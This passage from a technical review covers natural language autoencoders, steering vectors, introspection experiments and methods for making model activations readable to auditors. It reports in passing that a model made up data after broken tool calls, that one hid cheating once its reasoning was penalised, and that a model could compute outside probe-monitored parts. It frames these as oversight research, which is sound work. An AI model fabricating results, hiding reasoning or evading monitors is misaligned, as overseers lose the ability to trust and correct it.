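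*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which trains the target model to be easier to decode, similarly requires each claim to be true of the activation and grounded in it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from editing descriptions. In the couplet about a carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment gives stronger evidence. When Claude's instructions offered a reward for even numbers and a user asked for an odd one, Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit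 had changed only the description of the reward.

A verbalizer and reconstructor that had swapped "reward" and "penalty" would have failed this test, because the edit would have pushed Claude further toward even numbers. So the two words had not been swapped, and the state they described affected Claude's choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this state a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain kind of answer, since each would respond to the steering in the same way. The evidence came from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score. Likewise, the researchers confirmed the faulty Russian training examples by searching the training data, and the stored answer of 491 by drawing an attribution graph.

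Šekrst and Geld agree with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that an NLA's suggestions need independent confirmation. But they point out that no such confirmation is available where auditors most need it, such as for claims that a production model suspects it is being tested or has a hidden goal.

One proposal is to present the identifying and characterizing parts of a description separately. An auditor could then edit a characterization and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the characterization. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the characterization predicts. The proposal also includes treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the other claims. This is a sensible precaution, but a verbalizer's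 error rates for claims about texts and claims about thoughts may differ.

### Hints and broken tools

Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions about a model's processing that an experiment could answer. In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked it again. The square had caused the mistake if Qwen now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge then used the NLA's description of the activation at the final square to guess which kind each case was.

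Scores on this test improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving. Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and positions didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about the answer. There is no obvious reason for Qwen to represent whether it would have been right without the square, since that concerns a run that didn't happen.

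The test with a broken tool used 62 office tasks, such as checking a status, and included only the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions of the made-up passage used phrases such as "mock license records". The judge found signs of fabrication in only about 1% of honest transcripts, so the descriptions do respond to something specific. But a confident answer after a failed tool call would look suspicious to anyone reading the transcript, so the verbalizer could have recovered that much of the context and inferred that the answer was made up.

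Bazzani and Mossing found that with longer training, descriptions revealed less about a book's period or the solution of a math problem. This decline is an average over 12 training runs with four versions of the method, so it probably wasn't an accident of one run. One weakness of the math test is that the judge accepted any method that was plausible for the problem and the answer, whether or not Qwen had used it.

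### Unspoken arithmetic

Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt also looked for calculations that a model doesn't write down. They gave models about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions, asked for immediate answers, and had NLAs describe the activation just before each answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 45 correctly. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with each kind of content.

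| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84 | 47 | 78 | 38 |
| Singles out that answer | 42 | 0 | 44 | 10 |
| Hints at steps toward it | 76 | 14 | 60 | 21 |
| Gives a fairly coherent line of reasoning | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

Even the coherent descriptions may not reflect real reasoning. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and guessed the answer could make up suitable steps, and this would be easier when the answer is right. In one of the best examples, Gemma's description mentioned a special kind of number that explained its wrong answer, but Claude Opus inferred the same mistake from the problem and the answer alone.

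Accurate reconstruction couldn't establish that the descriptions were true. Hu and Greenblatt showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 some real descriptions, then had it write imitations for other problems from the problem statements alone. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten did just as well.

They also varied one number in a problem about buying cans of soup. For all three NLAs they tested, including one for Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation over these versions was closer to each activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. This can happen even if the NLA's usual FVE is high. In the earlier example, the activations had a spread of 0.8 and the NLA's error was 0.24, for an FVE of 0.7. If the versions of the soup problem have a spread of only 0.1 and the error stays the same, then within this set

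$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.24}{0.1} = -1.4$$

An overall FVE of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a description captures differences as small as a change in the price of a can. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the change in price, while Qwen's seemed to miss it entirely. The models may also have done little hidden reasoning, which would have left little for a description to reveal.

### Predicting what a model would have done

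Someone who knows why a model did something should be able to predict what would have changed its behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original NLA study.

They first collected examples of odd behavior in models' replies to real users' prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. An AI agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. When it renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the error.

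In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the rate of the behavior had changed by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed by at most 15. In some runs, Opus could also use one of the three tools up to five times, and an NLA could describe up to 32 activations each time.

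None of the tools improved the predictions, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another Claude model had spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorized, but at other times they misled the predictor, and the two effects canceled out.

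The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior. But among the edits that changed the behavior, the NLA's descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and saying what it does. The descriptions could still be true, since an accurate list of what the model represents can leave out which item affected the behavior.

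NLAs have done better on planted secrets, where they can report a word that the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve Taboo models whose secret word was "moon", "ship" or "snow". NLAs for the original models named the secret at 14% to 27% of positions, though they might have guessed it from the hints in the text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also recovered the secret word for most of their Taboo models by having NLAs describe activation differences. Karvonen and colleagues caution that these secrets come from narrow extra training, and that success with them may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

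### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction reward, which measures how close a single guess comes to the activation. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers and be equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the reconstructor must return one vector of length 1. If it returns (1, 0), the squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description does not improve the expected reward.

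The description earns nothing because the horizontal pair has the same mean, (0, 0), as all four activations together. If $\mu$ is the mean of the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible average error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|$$

so the reward ignores any information that leaves the mean unchanged. A description of the vertical pair would score 2 as well.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. The copy is $x = a h + b\,\epsilon$, where $h$ is the activation, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). It is actually (1, 0), $a$ is 0.8, and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6). Without a description, (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the copy equally well, and the best estimate is about (0.44, 0.44), with a squared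 error of 0.51. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and (0, −1), which moves the best estimate to about (0.87, 0) and reduces the error to 0.02.

The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

$$-\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\|^2\, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ runs from mostly noise to mostly signal. In the example, an ideal reconstructor would give "horizontal" a reward about $\log 2$ higher than it would give an uninformative description, which is the right amount for a description that rules out half of the possibilities.

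Lek and colleagues compared this method with ordinary NLA training on three models. Accuracy here means correctly answering questions about the source text from the description alone.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, ordinary | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
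| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA also produced fewer writing defects, but most claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. The method also wouldn't detect Bricman's swap. Exchanging "red" and "blue" in both directions would leave the reward the same, because it doesn't change which activations go with which description.

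Bazzani and Mossing tried the more direct approach of rewarding true claims. For each activation, Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to that point, four continuations of it, and several competing descriptions. It scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and they added this score to the reconstruction reward.

When they did this throughout training, the number of false claims fell, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event at Cornell University. The ordinary NLA invented a club at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less specific. The judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent them.

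Bazzani and Mossing therefore used the extra reward only in the last 50 steps of training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and vagueness, as rated by Opus 4.8, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. But the NLA became somewhat worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had inserted into activations.

This reward depends on whether a description matches the text Qwen read, so if Qwen misread a passage, an accurate description of the misreading would lose points. Claims about the model's inner state neither gain nor lose points, because the judge can't check them. The verbalizer therefore isn't directly trained to make claims like "the model suspects a test" accurately.

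## From English statements to activations

The simplest way to translate English into activations is to run the target model on a statement, such as "The user is Russian.", and record its activations at one layer. Unlike an NLA's reconstructor, this requires no training. If the four words and the full stop each count as one token, the result is a sequence of five activation vectors. An algorithm can recover the exact text from this sequence, so it contains everything in the statement.

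These vectors represent the state of a model that has just read the sentence. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian had not read such a sentence. If it represented the user as a Russian speaker, it had inferred this from other clues, and it was also preparing to reply in Russian. A model that has only read the statement may process it as a quotation, a grammar exercise or a lie, and will probably reply in English.

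The difference may also affect what a model can report. In Bazzani and Mossing's test with essays, Qwen3-8B seemed to have inferred the writer's native language but could not reliably state it. If it had read "The writer's native language is Korean", it could easily have stated the language.

The sequence also depends on much besides the statement's meaning. "This person comes from Russia." has six tokens, so its activations don't pair up with the first statement's five. Only the last two of those five come after the model has read "Russian", and the first of these two also reflects how likely the sentence is to end there. Putting the statement after a different paragraph also changes the activations.

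Subtraction removes some of this. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, researchers record the activation $h$ at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for many other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{Tell me about bread}) - \underset{w}{\text{average}}\; h(\text{Tell me about } w)$$

Subtraction cancels what the prompts share, such as the request and its format. Choosing what to subtract is harder for a whole statement. Subtracting "The user is French" from "The user is Russian" leaves the difference between two nationalities but cancels the information that the statement is about the user.

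Adding such a vector doesn't have the same effect as writing the word. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept vector at one of several positions and asked the model which position they had altered. They chose layers and strengths at which models did well at this task. When they wrote the concept word at that position instead of adding the vector, the models rarely identified the position.

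### Learning to write steering vectors

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a writer that turns a description into a steering vector. It is a copy of the target model without some of its later layers. It reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and outputs a vector $\Delta$, which the researchers add to the target model's activations at every position in one layer. If $x$ is a user's prompt and $y$ an example of the desired response, training minimizes

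$$-\log p\big(y \mid x,\; h \leftarrow h + \Delta\big)$$

so nobody needs to know the correct vector for a description. Any vector will do if it makes the target model produce the right kind of text.

The training set had about 16,000 descriptions, taken from the English labels of sparse autoencoder features. To test the writer, a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: answering the prompt, following the description and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-9B.

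| Method | Descriptions seen in training | New descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Writer reads only the description | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Writer also reads the user's prompt | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Writer also reads the target model's activations | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting, without steering | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The best vectors trained separately for each description scored 0.630. The writer matched this score on descriptions that were not in its training data, even without information about the prompt.

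The third row matters most for translation. The best writer produces a different vector for the same description depending on what the target model is processing, which suggests that an English description has no single best vector, even when the only aim is to change behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a later paper, goes further and describes a method called FLAS, which learns from the description how to move an activation from its current position.

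A high score shows only that the target model behaves as described, not that the vector resembles anything the model would produce on its own when it decides to write C code. The training also covers only descriptions of output, because a statement such as "The model privately suspects a test" has no example response to train on.

### Editing a description

The reconstructor's training is closer to what a translation requires, because its target is an activation that the model really produced. The edits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made to NLA descriptions test how well it does this. If $R$ is the reconstructor and $z'$ the edited version of a description $z$, the steering changes the activation $h$ to

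$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

Using the difference protects whatever the description leaves out. Take the earlier toy activation (3, 1, 2), which represents a collapsed bridge and people with Russian names, and ignore the rescaling. Suppose the reconstructor turns "a bridge has collapsed" into (2, 2, 2) and "a bridge is standing" into (0, 0, 2). Then

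$$(3, 1, 2) + (0, 0, 2) - (2, 2, 2) = (1, -1, 2)$$

The collapse is gone, and the bridge and the Russian names keep their original strengths. Patching, which replaces the whole activation, in this case with (0, 0, 2), would have deleted the names too.

For the couplet about a carrot, the edit replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". The researchers steered only at the end of the first line. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. Only about half the attempts succeeded, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

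Patching at the same position didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several positions, or be missing from the imperfect reconstruction. Patching did work consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the plan. So in Opus, the reconstructor translated a change to the description well enough to alter the rhyme, but its translation of the whole description didn't work as a replacement for the original state.

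Changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of an activation made Claude more willing to give the odd number a user had asked for, even though a formula in its instructions gave a reward of 0.2 for an even one. The researchers edited five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, averaged the differences, and added the average at that position. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, odd answers were much more common than with a random steering vector, and every answer was still a number.

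Claude's preference for even numbers was fragile to begin with. Changing the size of the reward changed how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

These results show that the reconstructor can turn a small change in wording into a vector with a fitting effect. They allow weaker interpretations besides the ones that Šekrst and Geld raise. A random vector is a weak baseline, and a vector meaning only "bad" might have discouraged even numbers just as well. Changing the description to say that even numbers are ugly would have tested this. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about the rest of the description. Both versions make the same other claims, true or false, so the contributions of those claims mostly cancel in the difference.

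Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would like to train the reconstructor to produce probes as well as steering vectors. An auditor could then write "the model thinks the user is lying" and get a probe direction without collecting examples. The auditor would still have to check that the probe measured the right thing.

### Writing a concept in and asking for it back

When researchers write a concept into a model, they know what a reader should find there, which they don't know in most tests of readers. For example, they can add a vector for bread and check whether a verbalizer mentions bread. A verbalizer and reconstructor that had swapped "red" and "blue" would fail this test, because the vector for red comes from the target model rather than the reconstructor.

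Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs this way with 58 concepts, which they added at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. The NLA was trained on activations from layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. An NLA can therefore miss a concept that is present in the model because it reads the wrong layer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked the target model to read its own activations. The prompt explained that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector, made by the subtraction described earlier. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, a model could have passed just because the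 vector made it more likely to write a word such as "bread".

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. It detected random vectors only when they were much stronger, and even then only 9 in 100.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for bread to the activations before that word, Claude more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. The vector therefore seems to have worked somewhat like an earlier intention to say "bread", which a model doesn't get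 from just reading the word.

Other researchers repeated the detection test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, including a version from which the researchers had removed the direction associated with refusing requests. The Qwen and Llama figures are for the best layer in each column and exclude incoherent answers.

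| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before assistant training | 40–42% | – | 42% |

The zeros for Qwen and Llama come from few trials. A model that raised a false alarm 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of raising none in 30. The last row shows that the untrained Gemma can't tell the two kinds of trial apart, though it would look far better at this than the finished assistant if we ignored false alarms.

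### Noticing without reading

Models report an injection much more often than they correctly name the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is. They think the correct names come mostly from the vector making its own word more likely while the model writes. Correct names became much rarer when they stopped adding the vector before the model began its answer, which supports this explanation. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming rely on largely separate parts of the model.

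If that is right, the model's ability to name the concept is weak evidence that it can read its own state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how much the wording of the test can help a model name the concept. The researchers supplied the start of the answer, in which the model says that it detects a thought about the word, and recorded only the next word. Mamba-3 gave the injected word in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99. These results are good evidence that the vectors meant what the researchers thought, but no evidence that either model noticed the vectors.

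Detection also has a simpler explanation, which is that the models may be sensitive to odd situations in general. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these as injections. When offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

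In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how easy such a task can be. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, added a strong vector to one of them, and asked the model which one they had altered. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time early in training, when the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). By the end of its training on text, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, a probe reached 37.2%. The vector leaves an obvious trace, so a model can report where the vector was added without a general ability to inspect its own computation.

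OLMo did this without assistant training, while Gemma needed that training to tell injections from ordinary trials. But the tasks differ, since OLMo only had to choose among nine sentences and never had to judge whether an injection had occurred.

Injection is useful for testing translators mainly because it exposes failures. A translator that can't detect a strong, constant "bread" will probably miss a passing suspicion. Detecting it shows only that the translator can name a single concept, in a state that the model would rarely reach on its own.

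### Making a model's states more like language

All these methods leave the target model's representations unchanged. Another approach is to make the representations easier to translate. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposed that AI systems store and exchange knowledge in a medium halfway between language and activations. An accompanying report, *QNRs*, calls the contents of this medium quasilinguistic neural representations. They use vectors in place of a sentence's words, and a graph linking those vectors in place of its grammar.

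In a representation of "the dog bit the man", one link could connect the bite to the dog as the biter, and another could connect it to the man as the one bitten. The vector for the dog could also carry details that would take paragraphs to describe. A person could read the structure directly but would still need each vector translated.

A reader of Drexler's post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* objected that neither the post nor the 2021 prospectus mentions drift, the tendency of representations to change as a system keeps learning. Drift is a practical problem. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto continued training some small models and found that the accuracy of existing probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. The activations still contained the information, and a simple map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes'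 accuracy. A dictionary for a learned medium would need similar updates as the system learns.

Bricman's 2022 proposal, representational tethers, would instead pull a model's representations toward English during training. He asked that the English version of a state have two properties named in the study of translation. These are adequacy, meaning that a second translator can recover the state from it, and fluency, meaning that it resembles what people write. A translation can be perfectly adequate but unreadable, like the vector written out in binary using two words for 0 and 1, or fluent but unrelated to the state, like an arbitrary sentence about the weather.

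If $V$ is the translator into English and $R$ the translator back, one could write the combined objective as

$$L_{\text{task}} + a\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2 + b\,F(V(h))$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $F$ measures how far the text is from normal writing, and $a$ and $b$ set how much each term counts. An NLA has similar terms but trains only the translators. Here the model itself changes too, so it can lower the loss by moving $h$ to a state that is easier to describe.

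Bricman also suggested sometimes replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the text. The model would then depend on the English text, and people could edit that text while the model ran. He acknowledged that a second of computation might take an hour to read.

Dingeto tried something close to the adequacy term, training a small model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This removed information. At every strength he tried, new probes could no longer recover facts that probes had recovered before, though the model predicted text as well as ever. The toy activation illustrates why. If the translators can convey (2, 2, 2) but not the Russian names, the model can reduce the error to zero by dropping the names from its activation.

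### Training a model to be decodable

Dingeto turned to this approach, in July 2026, after auditing the reconstruction test claim by claim. He replaced one claim in a description with a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction score fell:

$$\text{drop} = r(\text{description}) - r(\text{description with one claim changed})$$

Here $r$ is 0 for a reconstruction no closer than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. But masking the content words made the score fall sharply, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

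He also built NLAs for small models that read stories and market scenes generated from templates, where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. One code used a detail that the text had not yet revealed, so the activation couldn't have contained it. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. A second, independent reconstructor is therefore a useful check for this kind of code.

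His remedy, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read. Small linear classifiers, called heads, try to predict the facts from an activation, and the model trains together with them to minimize

$$L_{\text{text}} + w\,L_{\text{heads}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token and $w$ sets the importance of the heads. The correct answers come from outside the model, so it can't succeed by discarding the information. To make sure that the heads and the model hadn't developed a code of their own, he measured the result with new probes.

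In the template worlds, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The loss on text rose by only 0.001 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logs, so a rise of 0.01 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average.)

The results on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, were more mixed. The chosen facts were which words from a fixed list had appeared recently. With 64 words, the AUROC of new probes rose from about 0.8 to between 0.97 and 0.99, and the loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the probes did equally well, but the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by 13% to 18%. A model this small apparently can't keep hundreds of facts readable at one layer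 without predicting text less well.

New verbalizers on this model named words correctly 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% on an ordinary Pythia. The probes were much more reliable, so Dingeto recommends using them to check what the verbalizer writes. He tested this against an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the change that lowered the reconstruction score least. The probes still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while probes on the ordinary model did no better than chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list.

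### Changing the thinking or the surface

RECAP seems mostly to have made the model keep a separate, readable copy of some facts rather than reason in more human terms. When Dingeto altered the activation at the layer where the heads read it, the model's behavior hardly changed. The readability also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the heads. He warns that a model could do its real computation outside the part that the probes monitor.

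Bricman's replacement step acts more directly on the model's thinking, because later layers would have to work from whatever the English conveyed. However, it would have to cover every route by which information reaches those layers. If the model replaced the activation at only one position, later layers could still get the missing information from other positions. Nobody has shown how much ability a large model would lose if it had to pass all its intermediate results through readable sentences.

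Training on words can sometimes change more than what a model says. Counterfactual reflection training covered only what Claude Haiku 4.5 said when interrupted, but it also changed how the model worked when it wasn't interrupted. The training seems to have acted on directions that the model already used in its reasoning, whereas RECAP's heads can succeed with a copy that nothing else uses.

The choice of what to reward also matters. Dingeto cites earlier work in which researchers penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating, and the model learned to hide the cheating. RECAP doesn't create this incentive, because it rewards the heads for matching a fact, whether or not the fact is desirable. This requires a record of the fact, which the recent text provides for the words it contains but no text provides for when a model began to suspect a test. A developer who used guesses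 as labels would train the model to keep those guesses readable.
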